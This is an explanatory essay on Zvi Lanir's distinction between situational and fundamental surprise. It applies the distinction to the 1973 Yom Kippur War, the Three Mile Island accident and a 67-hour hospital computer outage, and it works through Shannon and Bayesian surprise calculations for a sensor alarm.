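# Fundamental and situational surprise in complex automated systems

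## What separates a situational surprise from a fundamental one?

A situational surprise is an unexpected event that people can fit into their existing beliefs once they learn a missing fact. A fundamental surprise refutes basic beliefs about how things work, and people have to rebuild those beliefs before they can explain what happened. The Israeli strategist Zvi Lanir introduced the distinction in a study of the October 1973 war between Israel and its neighbours. Safety researchers later applied it to nuclear power plants, hospitals and electricity grids, and it is now also relevant to people who supervise AI systems.

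The distinction matters for automation because the people who supervise a complex machine see only part of it. A pilot with the autopilot engaged, or an engineer in a control room, sees a few displays and fills in the rest from an operator's model: a set of beliefs about how the system works, what it can do and how it can fail. *Rethinking Resilience Analytics* (Eisenberg, Seager and Alderson, 2019), a paper on data-driven tools for running infrastructure, borrows a definition of a model as an abstraction that emphasises certain aspects of reality in order to understand a system. An operator's model always leaves some aspects out, because nobody could keep them all in mind and still run the machine. Most of these gaps never matter, but an operator is surprised when an event depends on something the model omits.

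People in aviation often confuse surprise with startle. David Woods, who has studied accidents and unexpected events in aviation, spaceflight and medicine for four decades, separated the two in a conversation with Shorrock, in *On Being Prepared to Be Surprised*. Startle is a physiological reflex triggered by a sharp, threatening signal. It delays a pilot's reaction and can disrupt the first scan of the instruments. Its strength varies a good deal from person to person, and Woods thinks people have very little control over it. Surprise is the recognition that something does not fit, or, in Woods's words, that "your model of the world does not match the world you're really in."

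Startle and surprise can each occur alone. Someone who watches a friend push a pin into a balloon still jumps, even though they expected the bang. A pilot who notices that a couple of minutes earlier the autopilot levelled off two thousand feet too low may feel no jolt and still be thoroughly surprised. Surprise has its own bodily signs, and *Surprise* (Reisenzein, Meyer and Niepel, 2012) lists raised eyebrows, widened eyes, a dropped jaw and sometimes a brief slowing of the heart. These signs can show an observer that a person is surprised, but not which of the person's beliefs will have to change.

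Lanir's distinction between situational and fundamental surprise can be applied to automation surprises, events in which automation does something its operator did not expect or cannot explain. Woods notes that operators classically ask what the automation is doing, why it is doing that, and what it will do next. The surprise is situational if the "why" has an answer the operator can readily accept, such as that a colleague changed a setting or a sensor iced over. It is fundamental if the operator could not have framed the right answer beforehand.

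### Lanir and the war of 1973

Lanir had trained at the Israeli military's Command and Staff College and held a doctorate from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, according to *Dr. Zvi Lanir*, a biography from the publisher eBook-Pro. His Hebrew book on fundamental surprise came out in 1983. Engineers and psychologists learned of the idea through an English report, *Fundamental Surprises*, which Decision Research in Eugene, Oregon, published in 1986.

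His case was the war that began on 6 October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. Israel won on the battlefield after 19 days, with substantial American help, but more than 2,600 of its soldiers died, and some of its leaders thought for a time that the state might fall.

*Surprise Attack*, an Israeli colonel's study of the war, shows how much Israel's defence had depended on advance warning (Chorev, 1996). Israel relied mainly on reservists, while its neighbours kept large standing armies, and it had little territory to fall back across. It therefore needed enough warning to call up the reserves before an attack. The plans assumed more than 48 hours' notice. The director of military intelligence had assured the general staff that he could provide it, but the Agranat Commission, the official inquiry after the war, found no grounds for that assurance.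 On 5 October the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, put the regular army and the air force on their highest alert but did not call up the reserves.

Israeli leaders saw signs of an attack but interpreted them through a belief in their own superiority. On 17 September the director of military intelligence told the general staff that the Arab states could not go to war for the moment because of Israel's air strength. Intelligence estimates put the earliest danger in 1975, and Dayan had said in July that he expected no general war for ten years. Anyone who believed that the enemy could not win, and would not start a war it could not win, would conclude that troop movements near the border meant something other than war.

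Both parts of that reasoning were wrong. President Sadat of Egypt wanted a limited war for a political result, which Egypt could achieve without defeating Israel. The Egyptian army had given up trying to match Israel in the air and relied instead on a dense screen of anti-aircraft missiles to keep Israeli aircraft away.

Much of what went wrong was still situational. Israel lacked a simple fact, the date of the attack. It knew that the Arab armies had received Soviet anti-aircraft and anti-tank missiles, but not how the soldiers would use them or how well they would work in battle. Lanir's claim was about what went wrong beyond these gaps in information.

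According to INSS (2025), an Israeli institute for security studies, the earliest work on surprise attacks attributed them to insufficient information, which implied that intelligence services should collect more. Scholars then noticed that the victims had usually held plenty of information, and began to blame analysis instead. *Early Warning Revisited* (Shapira, 2025) describes a mainstream literature that blames failures of imagination and a stubborn attachment to assumptions. The remedy would then be better analysts. Both explanations place the fault inside the intelligence service, so "intelligence failure" is a fair name for it.

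Lanir thought the name too narrow. He did criticise the analysts for judging strategic questions by induction from the accumulated record, which included the Arab armies' poor showing between 1967 and 1970. He thought that method suited tactical questions. But by Chorev's account, nobody in the Israeli leadership questioned the belief in Israel's superiority, and Chorev summarises Lanir as holding that a fundamental surprise is essentially a national problem. Shapira, a retired intelligence colonel who quotes the 1983 book, reports that for Lanir the war was a shock because Israelis discovered that their image of their society, as well as their army, was flawed. That image had grown out of "a distorted worldview" that developed gradually. A better spy could have supplied the date of the attack, and the reserves would have been in place, but Israelis would have gone on misjudging themselves.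 Scholars still dispute whether 1973 was a fundamental surprise, but the concept does not depend on that case.

### The lexicographer's wife

Lanir explained the distinction with a joke, which *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) reprints with his commentary. Noah Webster, the dictionary-maker, comes home unexpectedly and finds his wife in the arms of a servant. "You surprised me," she says. "And you have astonished me," he replies.

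The story is old and apocryphal. *Well, Anyway, He Did It*, a 1910 item in New Zealand's Marlborough Express, reverses the roles. Mrs Webster catches her husband pressing the pretty cook's hand and says she is surprised, and he corrects her English by saying that he is surprised and she is astonished. In both versions, the person who gets caught is surprised and the person who walks in is astonished. Lanir calls the first reaction a situational surprise and the second a fundamental one.

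The same event can give two people in the same room different kinds of surprise, so the kind depends on what each person believed when it happened, not on the event alone. Lanir found four differences between situational and fundamental surprise.

One difference is whether basic beliefs survive the surprise. Mrs Webster can keep her picture of herself, her husband and their marriage. She had always had to assume that he might find out, however careful she was. She was uncertain about the world outside her, and knew it. Webster had not recognised his own uncertainty, which reached well beyond his wife and the servant. To understand what he has seen, he has to rethink his whole view of his own life.

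The two kinds of surprise differ in whether one can say in advance what to watch for. Mrs Webster needed to watch for her husband arriving at the front door before his usual hour, and she could have posted a lookout. In principle, a warning system can be designed for any event that can be specified this clearly. Webster could not have designed one, because he did not know that there was an issue, and what he eventually saw was only, in Lanir's phrase, the tip of an iceberg.

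**One piece of information could have prevented a situational surprise, but not a fundamental one.** Mrs Webster would not have been surprised if she had known that her husband would be home early. Lanir says that no single piece of information would have prevented Webster's surprise. In *Fundamental On Situational Surprise*, a study of a computer failure at a hospital, Wears and Webb (2011) make the stronger, seemingly paradoxical claim that advance information about a fundamental surprise "actually causes the surprise."

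Suppose a neighbour had written to each of the Websters the day before. The neighbour tells Mrs Webster that her husband will be back at three the next day. She believes this easily, since husbands do sometimes come home early, and she changes her plans, so his return does not surprise her. The neighbour tells Webster that his wife is having an affair with the servant. He may refuse to believe it and be just as astonished the next day, or he may believe it and be astonished as he reads the note, in which case what he sees the next afternoon adds little. He could accept the news calmly only if he already thought such an affair possible in his marriage, and then he would not have been open to a fundamental surprise.

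A situational surprise is preventable because some fact would have predicted the event, and the person could have accepted that fact without changing their model of the system. In a fundamental surprise, any fact strong enough to predict the event contradicts that model. The person must either reject the fact or start rebuilding the model, and the surprise consists of this rebuilding.

Advance information can still help when a surprise is fundamental. A warning can bring the surprise forward, and an early surprise often does much less harm. Webster could have collected himself in private, and an army that discovers its mistake in peacetime loses fewer soldiers. The claim in Eisenberg and colleagues' summary table that advance information causes "even greater surprise" therefore looks too strong as a general rule. Lanir observes that there are usually warning signs, and that an outsider could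 have used them to work out the state of the Websters' marriage. Webster sees them too, but plays them down because they contradict what he believes. Israel's leaders handled reports of Egyptian preparations in much the same way in the autumn of 1973.

A fundamental surprise is harder to learn from than a situational one. Mrs Webster learns that her early warning was inadequate, and she can arrange a better one next time. Webster's lesson is painful, and he has several ways to avoid it. He can decide that the servant forced himself on an innocent woman or, failing that, that his wife had a momentary lapse. Either story lets him dismiss the servant or forgive his wife without changing his view of the world. Lanir saw in this a general human tendency to treat astonishment as if it were mere surprise. Safety researchers call the result the fundamental surprise error.

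These four differences are not independent. If an event contradicts a person's basic beliefs, it will not appear on any list of dangers drawn up from those beliefs, no fact the person would accept will predict it, and a local repair will leave the mistaken belief in place. The other three differences result from the refuted belief, so they can be used as signs of it. They are useful because it is hard to judge which of a person's beliefs are basic, and comparatively easy to ask what warning would have helped them.

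### Self-image, machinery and lists of threats

The safety researchers who borrowed the idea shifted its emphasis slightly. Woods and colleagues, following Lanir, describe a fundamental surprise as the sudden discovery that people's picture of themselves does not fit the world they live in. Their examples include the 1973 war and the Soviet launch of Sputnik, as Americans experienced it. Wears and Webb also mention this gap between self-image and reality, but when they list Lanir's differences they speak more plainly of beliefs about "how things work". That wording suits machines better, and it still covers self-image. An operator's model of a system always includes some beliefs about the operator, and these are often the ones that prove wrong, such as beliefs about which parts they control, whether they would notice a failure, and whether they understand the system.

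Intelligence writers define the two terms differently. For the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank, situational surprises come from known threats that analysts thought improbable at the time, and fundamental ones involve an actor or region that nobody had asked the intelligence services to watch. This definition is easier to apply than Lanir's, since one can look up what the services had orders to watch, but it draws a different distinction. Lanir's own leading example, the 1973 war, would probably not count as fundamental, because Egypt was at the top of any Israeli watch list. *The Strategic Surprise of 7 October as a Fundamental-Absurd Surprise*, an article in the Israeli military's journal Maarachot, stays closer to Lanir. It treats the Hamas attack of 2023 as a special type of fundamental surprise, in which something happens that the surprised side had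 not considered possible.

### A lottery and a thermostat

A situational surprise is unlikely but possible according to a person's understanding of the system, while a fundamental surprise is something that understanding rules out. Eisenberg and colleagues illustrate the difference with a lottery. Someone who buys a ticket and loses has experienced a normal event, with nothing to explain or learn. Someone who buys a ticket and wins has had a situational surprise. The odds may have been tens of millions to one, but the winner knows exactly what happened, and winning was the reason for buying the ticket. Someone who wins without buying a ticket has had a fundamental surprise, because they understood lotteries in a way that made this impossible.

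The lottery example also shows that the strength of a surprise is a poor guide to how much someone has to revise their beliefs. Lanir begins his comparison with intensity and calls astonishment more powerful than surprise, which is often true. But the jackpot winner is probably more shaken than anyone else in the example, even though their beliefs about lotteries are intact. A prize of only ten dollars on a ticket one never bought would still be a fundamental surprise, because it would contradict those beliefs.

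People can at first mistake either kind of surprise for the other. If it turns out that an aunt bought the ticket as a birthday present, that missing fact explains everything, and the surprise was situational even if it felt fundamental at the time.

The same tests work on a machine, such as a thermostat in a rented flat. The tenant has a simple model of it, in which the device measures the room's temperature, compares it with the number on the dial, and switches the heating on or off. One night the heating comes on at four in the morning, and the tenant discovers that the previous occupant left a timer setting in the thermostat's memory. Some weeks later, on a freezing evening, the heating goes off although the room is well below the number on the dial. The tenant learns that the electricity supplier can reach the thermostat over the internet and turn it down when demand is high.

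| Test | Heating on at four in the morning | Heating off on a freezing evening |
|---|---|---|
| Do basic beliefs survive? | Yes. The thermostat follows its settings, and one setting was unknown. | No. The tenant believed that the dial and the room temperature decide, and that nobody outside the flat has a say. |
| Could the tenant have said what to watch for? | Yes. Settings, sensor, battery and boiler are all on the obvious list. | No. A list made from the tenant's model has no entry for decisions taken at the supplier's office. |
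| Would one piece of information have prevented it? | Yes. A note about the timer would have been enough. | No. A letter announcing tomorrow's reduction would itself have been the shock. |
| Is it easy to learn from? | Yes. Delete the setting. | No. The tenant has to ask who else can control the device, what it reports about the flat, and whether other appliances work the same way. |

In the second case, the tenant may be tempted to change the battery. The heating will then come back on because the period of high demand has ended, but the tenant will wrongly conclude that the battery was to blame.

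Eisenberg and colleagues make a similar distinction for infrastructure. They describe a situational surprise as the failure of a known component, and a fundamental surprise as the failure of a previously unknown component, one that changes people's understanding of how the system works. The change in understanding matters more than whether the component was known. If the boiler had a spare fuse that the tenant had never heard of, and it blew, an unknown component would have failed, but the tenant's understanding of the heating would hardly have changed. The supplier's remote connection is different because it changes the tenant's understanding of who runs the heating.

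As with the Websters, people experienced the same cold evening differently. For the engineer who sent the command, it was a normal event. A neighbour who had agreed to remote control in return for a discount, and then forgotten about it, had a situational surprise that ended when they found the contract. Classifying an incident as situational or fundamental therefore requires saying whose model is in question, and in a large organisation the designers, operators and managers may have quite different models.

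### What happens afterwards

Lanir was more interested in nations and institutions than in individuals, and he described how a fundamental surprise unfolds in four phases. According to Woods and colleagues, the first phase is the event. In the second, reactions spread to issues that have little to do with the event, and these become crises too. In the third, the crises create an opportunity for fundamental learning, which means revising basic beliefs rather than repairing the particular fault, and this learning leads to practical changes. In the fourth, people absorb the changes and reach a new equilibrium.

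The spillover can look like hysteria to someone who thinks the event was situational. On Lanir's account it should be expected, because people had based many other judgements on the belief that collapsed, and those are now in question too. Webster will doubt not only his wife but also his friends, who perhaps knew, and his own powers of observation. Wears and Webb quote another of Lanir's images for cases where a small failure reveals a large one, in which plaster falls off a wall and exposes the cracks behind it. The fallen plaster does not explain how the cracks got there.

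In this scheme, learning depends on the crisis, so a quick local explanation that calms everybody down may also end the chance to learn. Woods and colleagues think the American nuclear industry did roughly this after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The last phase may also be no better than the state before the event, because an institution can settle on a patched version of the old belief or on a new one that is wrong in some other way.

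Israel went through something like the whole sequence after 1973. The Agranat Commission recommended ending military intelligence's monopoly on national estimates and called for a culture of critical thinking, and its conclusions shaped the Israeli services for decades. These changes were real, but they were mostly changes to intelligence, and most of the people whose removal the commission recommended were intelligence officers. Lanir wrote his book against this narrow reading. In 2013 Amos Yadlin, a former head of military intelligence, complained that the trauma had left the service too preoccupied with warning of war. Writing after the attack of October 2023, Shapira describes the Israeli army's traditional idea of early warning as aimed mainly at situational surprise, that is, at not being caught unprepared for the time or place of an enemy's attack.

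## Why are fundamental surprises so often explained as situational ones?

After an accident, an organisation can commit the fundamental surprise error as easily as Webster could. Woods and colleagues note that when people treat the surprise as situational, it seems to call for a limited response or none. The explanation they settle on is usually true but incomplete. A valve did stick, or an operator did press the wrong button, and somebody can replace the valve or retrain the operator. But people keep the belief that made the accident unthinkable, and they continue to design, staff and plan according to it.

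### "Human error" as an explanation

After accidents with complex machines, people usually make the fundamental surprise error by blaming the breakdown of a whole system of people and machines on human error alone. Woods and colleagues give the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, probably in part because of a mode error. A mode error is an instruction that would be right in one of a machine's settings but is wrong in its current one. How often people make mode errors depends a good deal on how clearly the machine is designed to display its setting. Airbus's director of flight safety nevertheless said that human engineering would not work "if the human does not want to read what is presented to him."

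Once the operator is blamed, managers discipline that person, tell everyone to follow the procedures more carefully and adjust the training. Engineers may conclude that people are the unreliable component and add more automation. The next crew works with the same confusing displays and conflicting goals, and may also have more automation to monitor.

People explain fundamental surprises as situational partly because of how they pick out causes. An accident nearly always has several necessary conditions, and people choose one of them as "the cause" by comparing the accident with what they regard as normal. After a fire that began with a dropped cigarette, nobody blames the oxygen in the room, but people would blame it in a laboratory that had deliberately excluded oxygen. Woods and colleagues point out that if everybody assumes that accidents come from broken equipment, environmental stress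 or misoperation, "human error" is a sensible answer once investigators have ruled out the equipment and the environment. This explains much of the fundamental surprise error. People take their candidate explanations from the same model that the accident has just refuted, so the right explanation may not be among them.

Hindsight makes poor performance look like the obvious explanation for a bad outcome. In an experiment by Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), anaesthetists reviewed otherwise identical cases and consistently rated the care as substandard when the outcome was bad and acceptable when it was neutral. Fischhoff (1975) found that people who know an outcome overestimate what they would have known without it. Warning them about this does not seem to help, but asking them to explain how other outcomes could have come about works somewhat better.

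Managers also have reasons to prefer a situational explanation. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, describes "filters" that protect senior decision makers from bad news. These managers blame a poor safety record on careless or incompetent operators, then support this view by listing the safety devices and procedures already in place. Reason finds the reaction understandable, but thinks it stops managers from discovering what would help.

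Reason also cites figures that show how misleading the label can be. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a body set up by the American nuclear industry, analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. It put 52 percent of them under human performance, which readers might take to mean operator error. But deficient procedures or documentation made up 43 percent of that category, and Reason estimates that operators initiated only about 8 percent of all the root causes. This estimate seems to count only failures to follow procedures. The operators' share would still be below a fifth if it also included every case of missing knowledge or training.

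Woods and colleagues accept that some actions are plainly mistakes, but they object when investigators stop at the mistake without asking why the action made sense to the person at the time.

### What the nuclear industry learned from Three Mile Island

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, a cooling malfunction began at a reactor on Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened and then failed to close, so cooling water escaped. The operators believed the valve had closed. They took a rising water level in one part of the system to mean there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the core melted. Local residents received no detectable dose of radiation above the natural background, but the accident destroyed the reactor.

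Before the accident at Three Mile Island, Woods and colleagues write, the industry could think of nuclear power as a purely technical system, in which every problem and its solution belonged to some branch of engineering. Planners prepared for large equipment failures, such as a break in one of the huge pipes that carry cooling water. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, in *The Need For Change* (1979), found that the industry had studied such breaks diligently and had come to think that if it could control them, it need not worry about lesser accidents.

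This left a gap. A large break requires such a fast response that automatic equipment has to provide it, but a small leak can develop slowly, and the outcome may depend on what the operators do. The industry had given much less thought to operators. Roger Mattson, an official at the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told the inquiry that people had regarded the operator as "a force for good". On that view, leaving operators out of a safety analysis was a cautious assumption, because they could only improve matters.

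The accident refuted this belief, because it resulted from several small faults combined with mistaken human assessments rather than from a single large failure. Woods and colleagues say that such an interaction had been inconceivable to the whole industry, which is a little too strong, since at least one engineer had conceived of it. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor system, described an incident at another plant in which operators had mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. He warned that in other circumstances this could cause a very serious accident and urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but nobody did. The type of valve that stuck had already failed eleven times elsewhere, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, but plants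 had not shared this experience. GAO's *Three Mile Island*, a review of eight investigations by the audit office of the US Congress, adds that the regulator had long known of many of the deficiencies and had considered most of them unimportant.

These warnings complicate the case because clear instructions about the emergency cooling would probably have prevented the accident, and the operators could have accepted them without rethinking anything. The surprise was therefore largely situational for the operators, but it was fundamental for the industry, which had the relevant facts and a model that gave it no reason to care about them. The error is easy to make because both descriptions are correct and better instructions would probably have worked.

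Several investigations called operator error the fundamental cause. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but did not think this explained much. It pointed to the operators' poor training, confusing procedures that could be read as recommending the wrong action, and a warning that was never sent. It wrote that the basic problems were "people-related", by which it meant the whole system that manufactures, operates and regulates nuclear plants. It called for fundamental changes in organisation, procedures and, above all, attitudes.

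Woods and colleagues think the first proposals matched the size of the problem. Investigators proposed new ways to show operators the state of the plant, new guidance for abnormal conditions, and a reorganisation of emergency roles. Woods and colleagues say the industry then concentrated on local, purely technological solutions instead.

Much of the evidence for this change comes from a National Research Council panel that the regulator itself commissioned and that reported in 1988. The panel described fundamental learning as a series of small steps that eventually add up to a new set of beliefs. The learning can stop early if people take partial knowledge, and the solutions based on it, to be complete. The panel thought this had happened after Three Mile Island.

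Early on, plants improved their training, acquired simulators, rewrote their procedures and redesigned their control rooms, adding displays that brought together the most important safety readings. The regulator started a research programme on human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, and some electricity companies hired specialists in the subject. But most of this work concerned the interface between operators and their controls. The panel's members drew the plant as nested layers, with the hardware at the centre, then the staff, then the management, and finally the economic and political surroundings. They argued that decisions in the outer layers affect how well operators can do their job. A crew's response to an alarm may depend on how managers organise shifts and whether they listen to complaints, as well as on the design of the display.

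The panel's chair, Neville Moray, presented its case at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing on NAS Human Factor Recommendations* (1988). The regulator's chairman, Lando Zech, opened by saying that operators deserved well-designed control rooms, usable procedures, helpful aids and good training, all of which belong to the layer the industry had already worked on. Moray spoke of the "demise" of the regulator's earlier human factors programme, which the regulator was by then restarting after most of the staff had left for other jobs. He said the industry was often hard to convince that hard engineering could not solve everything, though he thought this had begun to change.

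This evidence is weaker than it looks. Woods and colleagues cite the panel's report, which Moray edited with Beverly Huey, when they say that the basic system for running plants and responding to failures had not changed, so the two accounts count as roughly one judgement. The panel also had the job of recommending human factors research, and researchers with that job usually conclude that more is needed.

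Other writers think that the industry learned a great deal. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, describes an "extraordinary transformation" in the safety standards, operations and management of American nuclear plants. He credits much of it to self-regulation through INPO, which the industry created in response to the accident. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, many executives had until then treated a nuclear plant like any other power station and paid attention mainly to its output. INPO deals with senior executives as well as with managers and workers, and it borrowed ideas from the nuclear navy. Financial analysts use its ratings to assess electricity companies, and insurers use them to set premiums. These changes seem to go well beyond a local technical fix. One of the faults that the accident had exposed was that plants did not share reports of events. INPO's system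 for sharing them provided the figures that Reason used to argue against blaming operators.

There is also some statistical evidence. *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) studied reductions in the risk of unplanned outages at American plants after 1979. This risk has some bearing on safety because most unplanned outages begin with an emergency shutdown, which puts great stress on the equipment. But lower outage risk cannot settle the argument, because better simulators and displays could reduce outages even if nobody's basic beliefs had changed.

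The criticism that the industry treated the accident as merely a situational surprise seems too broad. It fits the regulator's treatment of human factors research quite well, but not INPO, which changed how companies managed their plants and learned from one another.

People in other countries have an even easier way to avoid the lesson of an accident. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences lists the usual responses of foreign nuclear experts, who say that they do not build their reactors that way, do not operate them that way, or already understand the physics involved. Western engineers could dismiss the 1986 Chernobyl disaster as the product of a different technology and a different kind of organisation. The Soviet reactor did have dangerous features that Western ones lacked. But engineers had seen signs of its design problems at plants near Leningrad in 1975 and in Lithuania in 1983,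 and the people responsible had essentially ignored them, which could happen with any design.

### A hospital without computers

*Fundamental On Situational Surprise*, by Wears and Webb, describes a hospital computer failure that nobody blamed on the operators. Shortly before midnight on a Monday, a large American teaching hospital and its regional outpatient clinics lost almost all of their computer systems.

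The incident began with a hardware fault in a network component. The staff replaced the component, but the system would not restart. Some years earlier, the hospital had begun and then abandoned a project called "high availability computing". Software modules from the project were still in the system, though nobody knew it, and they interfered with the restart.

The staff could not correct this at first because a second piece of hardware, an exception processor, had failed independently. They found and replaced it, but the system still would not start. The abandoned project had also changed who was permitted to read or alter the start-up files. As a result, nobody in the IT department could make the necessary repairs, and for years they had not noticed that they lacked this access.

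The outage lasted 67 hours. The hospital cancelled all planned operations on Wednesday and Thursday, including 52 major ones, and other hospitals took at least 70 of its ambulance cases. Laboratory tests and scans ran four to six hours late. The direct cost was nearly $4 million, not counting income lost from cancelled operations and diverted patients. As far as anyone knows, no patient was harmed and no stored data was lost.

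Staff improvised well. The hospital had a well-rehearsed emergency command team because the region has frequent hurricanes, and this team took charge of the computer failure. The emergency department tried a quick registration method that it had been about to introduce, but different departments used the same data field for different things, and some patients got "lost" in the system. Staff then switched to numbers and pre-printed armbands that the hospital kept for mass-casualty disasters. Finance staff, who could not produce any bills, carried orders and test results around the building.

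At first the hospital saw the failure as a situational surprise. This was reasonable, because hardware fails and a similar fault had brought down all of the hospital's computers 13 years earlier. Each major unit reviewed its own performance, and the command team combined the results into a list of 104 items. Wears and Webb describe these items as local and technically specific, but expect the list to be useful because another widespread computer failure is almost certain to happen some day, whatever its cause.

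The discovery about the permissions, by contrast, showed that the IT department was wrong about its own systems. It had assumed that it understood them and could maintain them, and that only sabotage could interfere with its "root" access, which is supposed to give an administrator control over everything. Vendors and consultants had been installing things for years, and nobody knew what else they had left behind.

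In response, the IT department reviewed earlier changes to the system and resolved not to let outside firms make undocumented ones. It demanded records of what installers had actually put in and who was involved. Its leaders accepted that they didn't fully know their own system and should expect further surprises. This is fundamental learning, but hardly any of it spread to the rest of the hospital.

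### Why the lesson stayed in the IT department

The order in which people learned things mattered a good deal. The hardware explanation came first, and a full understanding took about 36 hours, which would have been around midday on Wednesday. Until then, doctors and managers were working around what they knew as a hardware failure. They also had patients to look after and could not close the hospital to investigate, so they focused on whatever would help in the next few hours.

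The deeper explanation was also harder to understand than a broken part with no spare. Senior leaders without a technical background found it difficult to see why altered file permissions were alarming, because that requires knowing what root access is and why an IT department would assume it had it. Wears and Webb rejected the possibility that someone had played down an embarrassing discovery. The heads of IT explained everything they knew as soon as they knew it.

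The hospital coped well by improvising, which reduced the motive to ask what had nearly gone wrong. A planned replacement weakened that motive further. Nine months before the failure, the hospital's parent organisation had committed to a new electronic records system from a different vendor, and major parts of it were due to start working nine months after the failure. There seemed little point in studying the hidden faults of a system that would soon be replaced. Wears and Webb call this impression misleading, because the new system would take five years to introduce in full and outside firms would again be doing the installation.

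Nobody outside IT had the job of pursuing the question, either. Wears and Webb wrote in 2011 that health care computing had no safety oversight. Hospitals had built systems for billing and gradually come to depend on them for treating patients, so a fault could now delay a blood test as well as an invoice. Nuclear plants, by contrast, have a regulator that can demand an answer, though it sometimes asks the wrong question.

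The hospital case also shows that avoiding blame is not enough to stop people from explaining a fundamental surprise as a situational one. The hospital did not hunt for culprits or fire anyone as a scapegoat. During the outage, senior leaders shared an essay on how complex systems fail and largely agreed that it described their situation. They could accept that complex systems in general contain hidden faults without changing any specific belief about their own system.

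### When is a local repair the right response?

Wears and Webb call the hospital's response a classic fundamental surprise error, but they also say that there was no "correct" interpretation and that both the situational and the fundamental readings were valid and useful. The hospital was right to treat the failure as a hardware problem, because it was one. The two claims are compatible if its error was letting this situational reading displace the fundamental one.

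They also ask whether the clinical units needed fundamental learning at all. An emergency department has to be ready for computer failures but plays almost no part in preventing them. Its paper forms and spare armbands will work equally well whether the cause is a broken component, a forgotten module or a hurricane. A list of local repairs is the right response for such a unit, and investigating root access would waste its time.

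Deeper repairs also cost more, and their benefits are harder to predict. Woods and colleagues open their book with a parable in which some "enlightened people" tell an organisation that it, not the operator, caused an accident. The managers ask how they can know that the proposed changes "will be worth the fortunes required", and the enlightened people hesitate. The managers' question is fair, and an organisation that decides against an expensive reform has not necessarily failed to learn.

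The accusation can also become impossible to refute. If a company disagrees with its critics about what an accident means, the critics can call the disagreement denial. When another accident happens, hindsight will make the critics seem right, just as it makes an operator's mistake look obvious. A critic may also replace one favoured cause with another. When Moray told the regulator that Chernobyl had essentially been a management accident, Zech objected that there had been design problems too, and Moray agreed.

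Anyone who claims that an organisation has mistaken a fundamental surprise for a situational one should be able to name the refuted belief and a later decision that still depends on it. In the hospital, the belief was that the IT department knew what was on its systems. The emergency department made no decisions that depended on this, but senior leaders did, because they were buying a large new system from an outside vendor. If they required the vendor to document everything it installed, they had learned what they needed to, even if they never understood file permissions. If they expected the new system to make the problem disappear, they had made the mistake. Wears and Webb's account suggests the second, though they do not report what the contract required.

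It also matters whether the people with authority understood the deeper explanation before they set it aside. A manager who can explain it but judges that the remedy costs too much has made a choice. The hospital's leaders mostly had not understood it, so their inaction was not really a choice, though it might still have been harmless. The same distinction applies to the nuclear regulator's lapsed research programme. Ending it to save money would have been a decision about priorities, perhaps a poor one, whereas ending it because better control rooms seemed to have solved the problem would have been the fundamental surprise error.

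Later accidents are weaker evidence against an organisation's explanation of an earlier one than they appear. Complex systems go on failing even when people have learned from earlier failures, and anyone who looks hard enough can find a resemblance between almost any two accidents. Both problems affect the claim by Woods and colleagues that the lessons of Three Mile Island kept recurring, for which they give the example of a 1985 incident at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The evidence would be stronger if an organisation wrote down, when it made its repairs, which kinds of failure they should prevent. A later failure of one of those kinds would then count against its explanation, and critics could not change the criteria afterwards.

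## Can the line between the two kinds be drawn precisely?

Accusing an organisation of mistaking a fundamental surprise for a situational one requires a way to tell them apart. Lanir's four differences all depend on which beliefs count as basic, and careful people can disagree about that. Probability theory offers a stricter test. Suppose a person has a list of hypotheses about how a system works, each of which assigns probabilities to possible events. In a situational surprise, something improbable happens and the person shifts some belief from one hypothesis on the list to another. In a fundamental surprise, no hypothesis on the list accounts for the event, so the person has to add one.

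This captures most of what Lanir meant, but it needs one correction, because people sometimes add a hypothesis without changing their minds about anything important.

### An alarm from a known sensor

An operator looks after a pump with a single alarm. She knows that the pump is sound, so any alarm must be false. A healthy sensor gives a false alarm on one day in a hundred, and a degraded sensor on one day in ten. From the maintenance records, she estimates a probability of 0.9 that the alarm's sensor is healthy and 0.1 that it is degraded. One morning the alarm sounds.

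Her beliefs gave this event a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.019, or about 1 in 53. Its Shannon surprise, named after Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, is minus the logarithm of that probability. *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* calls it a very common measure of how unpredictable speech and music are. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. The alarm carries −log₂(0.019) = 5.7 bits, slightly less than six heads in a row.

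Shannon surprise measures how improbable the alarm was, but not how much the operator learned from it. To measure that, she needs Bayes' rule. She multiplies her belief in each hypothesis by the probability of the alarm under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one. The products are 0.009 for "healthy" and 0.010 for "degraded", which become 0.474 and 0.526 after rescaling. Before the alarm she thought the sensor was unlikely to be degraded, and now she thinks it is slightly more likely to be degraded than healthy.

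Bayesian surprise measures how far her beliefs have moved. It is the logarithm of the ratio of new belief to old for each hypothesis, averaged using the new beliefs as weights. Here that gives 0.526 × log₂(0.526/0.1) + 0.474 × log₂(0.474/0.9) = 0.82 bits. Itti and Baldi, who developed the measure, also proposed a unit for it, the "wow". According to *Novelty or Surprise?*, one wow corresponds to a doubling of belief in a hypothesis.

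*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022), which collects 18 mathematical definitions of surprise, defines Bayesian surprise differently, using the old beliefs as weights in the sum. This gives a value of 0.59 bits for the same alarm, so two published figures may not be comparable even when both are called Bayesian surprise.

*Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* shows that Shannon surprise equals Bayesian surprise plus a remainder, which reflects how improbable the event still looks to someone who has already updated their beliefs. The remainder accounts for 4.9 of the operator's 5.7 bits, so most of her surprise came from chance. Even a degraded sensor stays silent nine days out of ten.

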